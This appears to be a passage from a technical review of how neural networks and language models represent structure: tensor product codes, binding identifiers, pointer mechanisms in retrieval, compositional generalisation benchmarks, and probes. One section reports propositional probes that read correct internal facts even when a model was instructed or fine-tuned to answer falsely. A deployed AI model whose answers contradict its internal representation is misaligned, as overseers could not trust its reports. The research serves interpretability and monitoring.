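| Tense, prepositional phrase, earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Tense, relative clause, later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Tense, relative clause, earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

Matching edits always worked better than swapped ones. For prepositional phrases the contrast was almost total, which rules out the hypothesis that only word order matters. But for relative clauses, some swapped edits worked about half the time. GPT-OSS may use both grammatical position and word order in these sentences, or the codes for the two grammatical moves may be similar.

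This control supports grammatical roles, but it doesn't show that the network composes fillers and roles. If GPT-OSS had a separate, unrelated feature for each pairing, subtracting "clever-as-subject-adjective" and adding "clever-as-object-adjective" would have the same effect. The equation for Q M Z and V M Z would also hold, because it requires only that the code for a list be the sum of the codes for its pairings.

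### Pairings left out of the fit

To test the atomic-pairing hypothesis, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula again without certain pairings. For the small networks, they left out every list with A in first place, or B in second place, and so on. They then used the formula to construct codes for lists that contained these pairings. The networks themselves had trained on all the pairings.

We can fit the vector for A using lists where A appears later, and the vector for *first* using lists that start with other letters. As in the earlier example with "scientists" as the subject, the two vectors predict the missing code only if the network composes its codes by a general rule.

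The researchers compared the results with a generous baseline. Suppose the formula has no information about the pairings for A, C and D in A M C D Q W. Someone who knew which letters were left over could put them in the three empty places at random and be right one time in six. With n missing pairings, the chance is 1/n!, or about 4% for four.

An additional experiment confirms this reasoning with two artificial networks. One network's encoder used tensor products with random vectors, and the other's used a random, unrelated vector for each pairing. Both networks copied lists almost perfectly once their decoders were trained, and the formula fitted both well when no pairings were left out. When some were left out, the formula still worked well for the first network but failed completely for the second. Leaving out pairings can therefore distinguish composition from atomic pairings in a way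 that checking the fit on familiar pairings can't.

With enough dimensions, the formula can learn a list of atomic codes even if the network's own codes are regular. For this test, the researchers therefore fitted the formula with a penalty that favours using the same few dimensions for many fillers. For example, if two fillers have the values 3 and 4 on the same dimension, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but if those values lie on separate dimensions, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Role vectors get the same penalty.

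For the full-stop vectors of three language models, the penalty raised accuracy with five missing pairings from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. These figures come from the pairings used to choose the penalty's strength, but performance on a separate set was also well above the baseline for all seven models, except at the first layer in some cases. The penalty can make the formula regular without invalidating the test, because it can't make the network's codes for the missing pairings match the formula's predictions.

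Most of the small networks passed, but the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters did not. Some results varied considerably between copies. In GPT-OSS, with several pairings missing, the formula did much better than the baseline on every task except arithmetic. On the pairings used to choose the penalty, accuracy with two missing was 1.00 for Python and the three language tasks, 0.94 for syllogisms, and 0.43 for arithmetic, where the baseline was 0.50. GPT-OSS might treat numbers in expressions differently, or the low arithmetic score could come from noise in the fit.

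The GPT-OSS results are the strongest evidence, because the model itself had to produce the right answer from codes that the formula predicted for missing pairings. They support the claims that a general rule combines the parts and that later computation can use the result. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also have atomic features.

However, the test doesn't show that a network could represent a pairing missing from its *own* training. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, which stores a separate vector for each word. Training may arrange these vectors so regularly that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, the model would have no vector for it.

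### How much a good fit identifies

Researchers have to supply the role scheme, and a scheme that fits may draw more distinctions than the network does. McCoy and colleagues point out that bidirectional roles could perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula could give the same vector to all roles with the same left-to-right position. They did not try simplifying the scheme until accuracy fell, which would be needed to find out which distinctions the network makes. They aimed to show that some tensor product code fits, rather than to identify which one.

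The roles supplied for GPT-OSS contain a good deal of analysis. In arithmetic, for example, a number's role specifies its position, whether it is negative, and which operators have appeared so far. The version by Soulos and colleagues learns its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose the supervised version to study how a network encodes structure when they already had a good idea of what it encodes.

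A substitute vector can also work without reproducing everything in the original. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of formula to other networks. With the substitute vectors, six small recurrent networks gave the right output 99.97% of the time, although the formula accounted for only about 94% of the variation in the original vectors. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, they report only that it accounted for more than 60%. The remaining variation may be irrelevant to these tasks, but it could contain another kind of structure that matters elsewhere.

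A successful fit also doesn't show that a network uses tensor products in particular. Researchers have proposed other ways to bind fillers to roles in vectors, such as holographic reduced representations and binary spatter codes. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major proposals are special cases of a tensor product followed by an affine map, so DISCOVER can fit a network that uses any of them but can't identify which one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network does what these codes have in common, which is to combine each filler with its role by a kind of multiplication and then add the results. They make no claim about how a network produces such codes, and don't suggest that it calculates tensor products.

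Another group found similar results in the Othello model, whose linear probes read the state of each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that these probes share a structure, which they could break down into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that binds the two. Directions that look atomic may therefore be products of parts. But this evidence comes from decoding, so it bears less directly on whether the model uses those parts.

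McCoy and colleagues think their results favour the view that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly, a middle position in the old debate about connectionism. They note that edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. That inference is uncertain, because edits could also fail if the network's code were exact but the researchers' roles or fitted vectors were slightly wrong.

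The experiments cover a narrow range of inputs. McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences and problems from templates, and used even stricter templates for most of the tests with missing pairings. A simple program could also perform every task perfectly. The researchers leave open how networks represent ordinary language, where understanding a sentence also depends on idioms, context and what is likely to be true.

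## How do language models keep track of which property belongs to which entity?

Suppose a language model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Anna lives in Ghana" and must then say where Greg lives. The information comes from the prompt, not its training, so whatever links Greg to Italy must be in the model's activations. The tensor product codes fitted to the full stop packed a whole sentence into one vector. But a transformer also keeps a separate vector for every token, so it could store Greg and Italy in separate vectors and mark them as belonging together.

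### A shared tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a *binding identifier*. In their account, the model adds the tag to the vector for the word:

Greg + n₁, Italy + c₁, Anna + n₂, Ghana + c₂.

n₁ and c₁ are the name and country versions of the first tag. To answer a question about Greg, later layers select the country whose tag matches his. Addition failed for "cats chase dogs" because everything ended up in a single sum, but here each token has its own sum.

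Most of their experiments used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The prompts said that each person lived in the capital city of some country and asked for the city, so the model also had to recall, for example, that Italy's capital is Rome.

If the account is right, it should be possible to replace one country's activations with another's. The researchers replaced Italy's activations with those at the first country in another text, say Peru. The model then answered as if Greg lived in Peru, and its answer about Anna didn't change. When they also replaced Greg's activations, the model paired the new name with the new country, and when asked about Greg, it assigned roughly equal probabilities to the candidate answers.

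The researchers also tested whether the model linked names to countries by their closeness in the text. LLaMA, like GPT-OSS, uses position only in attention, so researchers can change a stored activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Swapping those of the countries produced a small shift towards whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which name the question asked about. This rules out a lookup based only on where the words are. The tag could still record the order in which the pairs appeared, because the model had assigned it before the researchers changed the apparent positions.

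### Swapping the tags

The additive account makes the more precise prediction that adding c₂ − c₁ to Italy's activation and subtracting it from Ghana's should swap the two tags, so that the model places Greg in Ghana. Swapping the tags on the names instead should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated c₂ − c₁ by averaging the difference between the second and first countries' activations over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out.

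| Tags exchanged | Original answer kept, first person | Original answer kept, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is especially good evidence, because a second edit would be unlikely to repair damage done by the first. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The result also counts against atomic pairings of countries with tags, because if the pairings were atomic, a single average vector would not work for every country.

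The tags affect inference as well as recall. In a harder task, the prompt also said what the resident of each of several cities liked, and the model had to work out a named person's favourite colour. A LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters got 73% and 79% right for the two people. Exchanging one set of tags reduced accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both sets brought it back to 71% and 77%.

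Feng and Steinhardt found that sums of multiples of these tag vectors also work as tags, so the tags occupy a *binding subspace*. When two tags are too close together, the model's accuracy falls to about 50%. When the text mentioned three people, tags estimated from sentences about countries gave an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for tags from sentences about people's favourite fruits, 0.71 for tags from sentences about coloured shapes, and 0.31 for random vectors. The swaps worked better in larger models.

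But the same researchers found a task in which a model did not rely on tags. They gave Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned relative of LLaMA, a list of answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and a second list with the letters exchanged. Copying the activations at the last two tokens of each line from one list to the other switched the model's answers almost completely. If the model had relied on tags, the copying should have made no difference, because those tokens and their tags are the same in both lists. The model must have stored the letter itself with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

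### Reading out LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

On the tag account, no single activation stands for the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt therefore built a method that assembles propositions from several tokens and tested it on Tulu-2-13b, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

A probe for names first runs on every token. It has one direction for each of 60 names, which is the average activation for that name minus the average over all the names. The probe outputs the name whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, or nothing if every inner product is below a threshold. In the example, it should find Greg at one token and Anna at another. A similar probe finds countries, but it covers only 16 and Ghana isn't one of them, so the example would need a seventeenth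 direction.

The method then needs a test of binding. To find the relevant directions, the researchers moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could no longer match names with countries. They then calculated which small changes to the names and countries would restore the right answers. A change on one side does nothing without a matching change on the other, so they used second derivatives, which measure the joint effect of two changes. The strongest 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the binding information. The similarity of two tokens s and t is

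d(s, t) = σ₁²s₁t₁ + σ₂²s₂t₂ + …,

where s₁ and t₁ are the tokens' coordinates on the first direction, and σ₁ is that direction's strength.

Suppose two directions have strengths 2 and 1, and the coordinates are (1, 0) for Greg, (−1, 1) for Anna and (0.9, 0.1) for Italy. Italy's similarity to Greg is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and its similarity to Anna is −3.6 + 0.1 = −3.5, so the method pairs Italy with Greg and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

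The probes find "Greg" and "Italy" in the activations, but not "LivesIn". The method adds "LivesIn" because Italy is a country, and countries appear in its small world only as places where people live. Given "Greg hates Italy", it would presumably still output LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

### Accuracy, and answers that contradict the activations

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on template sentences about two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation, then tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from such facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact. They repeated both tests after inserting "Always answer the opposite" before the text.

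Each cell in the table gives two scores. The first is the share of texts for which all six propositions were right. The second is the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list divided by the number in either. If the method swapped the two people's countries but got everything else right, the index would be 4/8, or 0.5.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Asking, "opposite" inserted | Probes, "opposite" inserted |
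|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.07, 0.49 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.90 | 0.04, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40, 0.78 | 0.26, 0.78 | 0.06, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.76 |

The binding test is essential to these results. Replacing it with a random subspace lowered the index on the templates to 0.33, the score for assigning three of the six properties to the wrong person (3/9). The method then did no better than guessing who had which property.

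The inserted instruction drastically changed the model's answers but barely affected the probes. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish. The model's answers then scored 0.00 on both measures, while the probes scored 0.09 and 0.68. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often form a faithful internal representation of the text even when their answers are unfaithful to it.

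The results show that the right pairings can remain in the activations even when the model's answers contradict them. This is not very surprising, because a model needs the right pairing to answer the opposite, or to avoid the right answer as its fine-tuning requires. An intact pairing also does not show that the model believes the text, since it could equally represent the contents of a story.

A third experiment avoids the first problem because it didn't call for wrong answers. The texts stated the genders of two people whose occupations either fitted gender stereotypes or went against them. Both the model's answers and the binding test were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, though the binding test was significantly less biased. Some of the bias had therefore affected the internal pairing before the model answered.

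The binding subspace also partly reflects word order. For texts such as "Greg and Anna are friends. The latter lives in Ghana. The former lives in Italy", the method got every pairing right 44% of the time. Random pairing would score 25%, and pairing by order would score 0%. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third, although swapping their tags within the subspace still worked.

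### Position, name or pointer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) summarises a pattern that several groups later found in how models answer questions. By the time the model has processed "Italy", that token also holds information about Greg, which serves as an address. The last token of the question then acquires a pointer that matches this address, and attention uses the match to retrieve "Italy".

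Prakash and colleagues named this pattern a *lookback* in their study of how models track characters' beliefs. As evidence for the pattern, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite work by Wu, Geiger and Millière on how transformers learn variable binding in symbolic programs. A program that sets x to 5 and later uses x poses a similar problem, with x in place of Greg and 5 in place of Italy.

The pointer could contain at least three things. For the question "Where does Greg live?", a *positional* pointer selects the first pair, and a *lexical* pointer selects the pair that contains Greg. A *reflexive* pointer points directly to Italy, using information that originated at the Italy token.

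The model needs the reflexive pointer to answer questions such as "Who lives in Italy?" Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so Greg's token, which comes before Italy, can't store anything about Italy. The model therefore can't find Greg by searching for a name with Italy in its address. It must first get a pointer to him another way.

Two pairs are too few to tell the three pointers apart, because the experiment needs a different answer for each pointer and a fourth for when the intervention has no effect. Suppose the base text adds "Tom lives in Peru. Eve lives in Japan" to the original sentences, and the question is where Eve lives. The source text pairs Anna with Italy, Greg with Peru, Tom with Ghana and Eve with Japan, in that order, and the question is where Greg lives. An interchange intervention then replaces the base's activation at the last token with the source's.

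| What the activation contains | Base model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing used for retrieval | Japan |
| "The second pair" | Ghana |
| "The pair with Greg" | Italy |
| A pointer to Peru | Peru |

An answer of "Peru" is ambiguous because the activation might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used source texts whose answer didn't appear in the base text. If the activation held that answer, the model should have given it. The model didn't give it when they transplanted the activation from the layer just before retrieval, but did when they used the next layer. The activation from the earlier layer apparently held a pointer whose target was missing from the base text.

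### What happens with twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran such experiments on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups of entities in the text, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, as if the pointer gave only an approximate position.

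The lexical and reflexive pointers compensated for this. The lexical pointer mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive pointer when it came first. When the answer was in the middle of a group of three, the model used both.

The researchers combined the three pointers in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

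The pointers select groups p, l and r. Each square bracket equals 1 if its equation is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w determine each pointer's influence. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. With a width of 0.5, a neighbouring group gets 14% of the value at the centre. With a width of 3, it gets 95%, so the curve hardly distinguishes the tenth group from the ninth.

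They fitted the formula to one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared its predictions with the model's probabilities after new interventions. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, it scored 0.95. A purely positional account that put all the probability on group p scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Without the reflexive pointer, the formula's score fell to 0.69 for answers that came first in their group, but only to 0.92 for those that came last. Without the lexical pointer, the scores were 0.94 and 0.75, respectively.

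These findings explain why the early experiments seemed to reveal one simple mechanism. In a text with two pairs, every pair is either first or last, and position works best in those two places. An average over many groups can hide such differences. Li and colleagues, who sort inputs by whether transplants succeed, used a binding task adapted from this one. Their initial causal hypothesis was again informative but imperfect.

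When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical pointer weakened. They suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

### Combining and updating facts

Many questions require more than one link. If a text says "Greg is in Italy" and "Greg has the ball", a model can infer that the ball is in Italy by first finding who has the ball and then finding his country. A correct answer doesn't show that the part of the network that represents the countries made this inference, because another part might have computed "Italy" and passed it on.

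*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) separates these possibilities with a similar transplant. Suppose that in the source text Anna has the ball and lives in Peru, while in the base text Greg has the ball and lives in Italy, and Anna lives in Ghana. We transplant the message about who has the ball from the source to the base, then ask where the person with the ball lives. If the receiving part doesn't use the message, the answer is Italy. If it only passes on an answer worked out elsewhere, the answer is Peru. If it looks up Anna in its own memory, the answer is Ghana, which is correct in neither text.

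He and Wu tested this on small language models built so that one module stored who held each object and another stored where each person was. The transplant produced the third kind of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. It worked by changing what the receiving module looked up, since restoring only that module's original memory queries undid the effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

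This shows that a network can learn to combine links by using one result as the pointer for the next search. It doesn't show that ordinary language models usually do so, because the design left these networks only one channel between the modules. Even two models that differed only in their training data used different methods. One passed on finished answers and the other combined the facts, although measuring accuracy, cutting the channel and doing a standard transplant gave the same results for both. He and Wu report that their tests also work on a pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

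Facts can also change. If the text continues "Greg moves to Ghana", the tag linking Greg to Italy is out of date. The model could maintain an updated list of where everyone lives, or work out the current answer when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for such a list in Llama-3.1-70B, using texts about the changing contents of seven boxes. Its probes of the residual stream at the final token found no consistent record of what all the boxes held. A better probe might find one, but the result fits the evidence that models leave information at separate tokens and retrieve it as needed.

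### One rule or several devices?

The tags are a fairly general way of marking what belongs together. They work for different names and countries, and largely transfer from one subject to another. But models retrieve answers using several partial mechanisms, and how much each one matters depends on where the answer is and how many groups there are. Direct binding in multiple-choice questions is another exception. By contrast, a classical program with 20 stored variables would find the tenth as reliably as the first.

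Unreliable retrieval doesn't by itself show that the representations lack structure, since people also remember the beginning and end of a list best. The kind of error matters more. A model that answers with the country from a neighbouring pair still represents the countries and has only failed to match the right one to Greg. We would expect such errors if the model stores the parts separately from the links between them.

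There is a larger gap in the evidence about roles. The tag on "Greg" and "Italy" marks that they belong together, but it doesn't have to mark which is the resident and which the country, because names and countries are different kinds of word. The same is true of the main tasks in Feng and Steinhardt and in Gur-Arieh and colleagues, where the kind of word always reveals the role. In "Greg loves Anna. Tom loves Eve", a tag for each sentence would pair the right people without marking who loves whom. The model would also need to mark the role, as GPT-OSS apparently does when researchers move an adjective from subject to object. An experiment on such sentences could exchange the tags of Greg and Tom while keeping their roles, and separately exchange the roles of Greg and Anna while keeping their tag. If the model used both tags and roles by general rules, its answers after the first exchange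 should be that Tom loves Anna and Greg loves Eve, and after the second that Anna loves Greg.

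## Does success on new combinations show structure inside the network?

Researchers use "compositional generalisation" for two different tests. In one, they keep certain combinations of familiar parts out of a model's training and check whether the model can handle them. In the other, they keep combinations out of the data used to fit an interpretability method and check whether the method still works on them. McCoy and colleagues' experiment with missing pairings was of the second kind, since it tested their formula rather than the networks. Tests of the model itself are older, and people often treat success on them as evidence that the model's representations are structured.

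### SCAN and meta-learning

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, the correct sequence for "jump left" is LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

| Commands left out of training | Best average accuracy on them |
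|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, training included "turn left" or "jump" only as a command by itself. But the action LTURN also appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". The networks therefore had much more evidence about how to use LTURN than JUMP.

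Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, explain such differences using levels of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994. A *weakly* systematic system can handle a new sentence if every word in it has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A *strongly* systematic system can also handle words in positions where they have not appeared before. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split tests only weak systematicity, while the "jump" split is meant to test strong systematicity.

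Even the harder splits may not require composition. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that very simple models can do well on SCAN without it. One reason is that the actions in an answer depend on each other much less than the words in a natural sentence do.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) later got a standard transformer to pass the "jump" test. They trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words changed. Each task tested the network on new combinations after a few examples, so it had to learn how to work out what a word meant and use it. Its error rate on "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer without this training. In a similar task with an invented language, people gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%.

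The network still failed every item in SCAN's length test, and every item with new sentence structures in COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practised ones. Because the meanings of words changed during training, "walk twice" could require JUMP JUMP, so the network presumably also got practice producing JUMP. A standard network can therefore acquire this skill, but the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

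### Where language models stand

SCAN and COGS are still standard benchmarks, as *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) illustrates. But *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points out that such benchmarks rank models in different orders, so at least some of them probably don't measure the intended ability well. The original experiment is also hard to repeat with a large language model, because researchers would need to know that its enormous training text lacked the relevant combinations.

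Another test is whether a model can combine facts it knows separately. The *compositionality gap* is the fraction of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets every step right. For example, a model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, but fail to give the author's birth year when given only the title.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks. It fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for one with 405 billion. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which can both reason in text before they answer, had gaps of 31% and 18%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The gap also doesn't test held-out combinations, since the training text may have stated some of the combined facts directly.

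### Two routes to the right answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined how the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reaches its correct answers. They used 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), including translation, arithmetic, factual recall and reversing words. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, but no instructions.

They looked for the intermediate value f(x) using the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer. This ranks every token in the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. They scored each value by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth, and took the highest score across the layers. When the two operations could be done in either order, they also counted g(x) as an intermediate value.

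| Task | Example | Sign of an intermediate value |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish translation | bogus → authentic → auténtico | Strong in nearly every case |
| Film's director, then birth year | *Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942 | Almost none in nearly every case |
| Add 100, then double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 | Varies widely between cases |

The analysis covered the 12 tasks for which the model got both the single steps and the combination right on at least ten examples. Of these examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model has two ways of processing such tasks, a *compositional* route through the intermediate value and a *direct* route from x to the answer.

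The route was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks). Intermediate values were also clearly visible in many cases where the model was wrong.

The arrangement of the model's input and output vectors was a better predictor of how strongly an intermediate value showed up. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that could be added to the vector for x to give approximately the output vector for the answer. The better this worked, the weaker the sign of an intermediate value (r² = 0.65, and 0.66 on average across five models). They suggest that models may treat a well-represented relation as a single operation and compose only when they lack one. However, the measure gives high scores to vectors that are close to the right answer. If the vectors for birth years are all similar, a vector close to their average will score well without identifying the correct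 year. The relationship was also weaker with another method of decoding the intermediate values (r² = 0.30).

Like a probe, the logit lens can miss a value that is there or detect one that has no effect on the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether such values affect the answer by transplanting activations between tasks that share f (here, taking the opposite) but not g (translating). Suppose the model is computing the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", and we insert an activation from a run that computes the German word for the opposite of "philosophical". If the activation holds "practical" and later layers translate it, the model's output should shift toward the Spanish word for "practical".

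In the translation tasks, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 on average, while the predicted new answer's score rose by only 0.20. The German answer's score rose by 0.24, so the activation may also have carried that answer or the instruction to use German. The effects were smaller in tasks that went from a product to its company and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters. Transplants between the tasks of adding 10 and adding 100 before doubling mainly favoured the source run's final answer. The evidence that later layers use the intermediate value is therefore good for translation but much weaker for the other tasks.

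### An intermediate value that later layers use

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence from a different task. One prompt says that an event is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model must supply. To answer "July", the model has to work out the two-month gap, which the prompt never states.

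They ran the prompt with every combination of three months and split the activation at the last token into parts that depend on one month, on two months jointly, or on all three. Suppose there were only two possible months, and one coordinate was 1 when the first two dates fell in the same month and 0 otherwise. Fixing either date's month would leave the coordinate's average at 0.5, so neither month alone would explain any of the variation. The whole difference from that average, +0.5 or −0.5, would go in the part that depends on the two months jointly.

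In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the part for the first pair of months was organised by the gap between them. Removing it sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the part for all three months was organised by the answer, and removing that part, rather than the first-pair part, harmed accuracy. When the first-pair part was removed at layer 15, the later part did not form normally.

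They also replaced the average vector for one gap with the average for a gap four months longer, which moved the model towards an answer four months later. Vectors for gaps between clock times had similar effects when inserted into prompts about months. The two stages occurred in the same order in all seven models tested.

The parts for the other two pairs of months were also organised by the gap between the two months, but removing those parts made little difference. The same geometry appeared when the prompt merely listed three months. A researcher who looked only at the geometry would have found three meaningful gaps, although the model relied on just one.

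### Why behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary

Correct answers alone don't show how a model reached them. A model that answers "1942" when asked for the birth year of *Cape Fear*'s director could have memorised that answer, or it could have found the director and then his birth year. A test can rule out memorised answers only if the combinations it uses were absent from training.

Even then, success may not require a compositional code. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which artificial agents learned to communicate and could handle unseen combinations, although their messages were not strongly compositional. This evidence is only suggestive, because the messages could have had a structure that the researchers' measures missed. Vegner and colleagues note that on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, a model that behaves systematically on a properly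 designed test must have systematic representations. They add that proving a particular model has them would still require looking inside it.

Failure on new combinations is also ambiguous, because a network can represent the parts properly and still make errors when using them. *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested a memory that is structured by design, since it binds entities and relations with holographic reduced representations. One version ranked the correct intermediate entity first in more than 84% of cases. Yet the second step failed, so accuracy on two-step questions was only 0.017%, close to the 0.007% expected by chance.

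Something similar can happen in a transformer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only some of them. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second step used a fact from those training questions, even if the first step did not. If the second step used any other fact, accuracy stayed near chance.

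Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer when Zhang and colleagues replaced the intermediate entity's activation with one for the same entity from a different fact. The lower layers had therefore learned a reusable representation of the entity. The problem was in the upper layers. On single-fact questions, the lower layers already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to pass it on and weren't trained to look up those facts from an internally represented entity. When the researchers trained just the upper layers to do this, without any two-step questions, performance improved substantially.

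This network counts as structured if structure only requires a reusable part, but not if later computation must also be able to use that part in a general way. People also answered incorrectly about a fifth of the time in Lake and Baroni's task, which is hardly a reason to deny that their thoughts have structure.

### What errors and training data add

The kinds of mistakes a model makes can be more informative than its score. Lake and Baroni examined one of the networks that did well on "turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. These errors are strong evidence that the network had not learned a general rule for "and", even though its accuracy was about 90%.

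Errors can also suggest where a process broke down. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models got nearly all the single facts right, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions correctly. A typical mistake was giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. The model may have completed the first step and stopped, although a simple association between Hamlet and Denmark would produce the same error.

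Human-like errors are weaker evidence if researchers trained the model to make them. In the 2023 experiment, both people and the network sometimes translated each word into exactly one symbol, as if none of the words were instructions to repeat or rearrange others. But Lake and Baroni had included such errors in the training data at roughly the rate people made them.

Control over training also lets researchers measure how many examples a model needs before it handles new combinations well. When Lake and Baroni added 8 different combined "jump" commands to the original training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. It reached 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A network that had learned a rule for combining commands should not have needed so many examples of one verb, although the last figure alone might suggest such a rule.

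Invented facts also let researchers be sure that a model hasn't memorised the combined answer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used 100,000 individuals and asked models two-step questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Models usually failed on individuals left out of the two-step training, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

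The same approach could test whether the compositional route helps models generalise, which Khandelwal and Pavlick expect but did not investigate. Researchers could train a model on invented films, directors and birth years, directly linking only half of the films to their director's birth year. If the direct route depends on memorised combinations, it should work only for that half. For the other films, the model should represent the director before reaching the correct year, and replacing that representation should change its answer.

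## Do sparse autoencoders and probes find parts that recombine?

Researchers can test probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on combinations left out of the data used to fit them, as McCoy and colleagues did with their formula. A method that has found a real part of a model's representations should still find it in new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a probe for French is trained only on French texts about cooking and English texts about football. If it fails on French texts about football, it has not isolated French and may have been detecting cooking.

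### A new pair of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, show how a probe can be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts and still fail on a new one. In their simplest case, a layer with two neurons encodes three concepts. At most two concepts are active at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Concepts 1 and 2 occur together in the training data, as do concepts 2 and 3, but concepts 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. The probe has to classify whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5.

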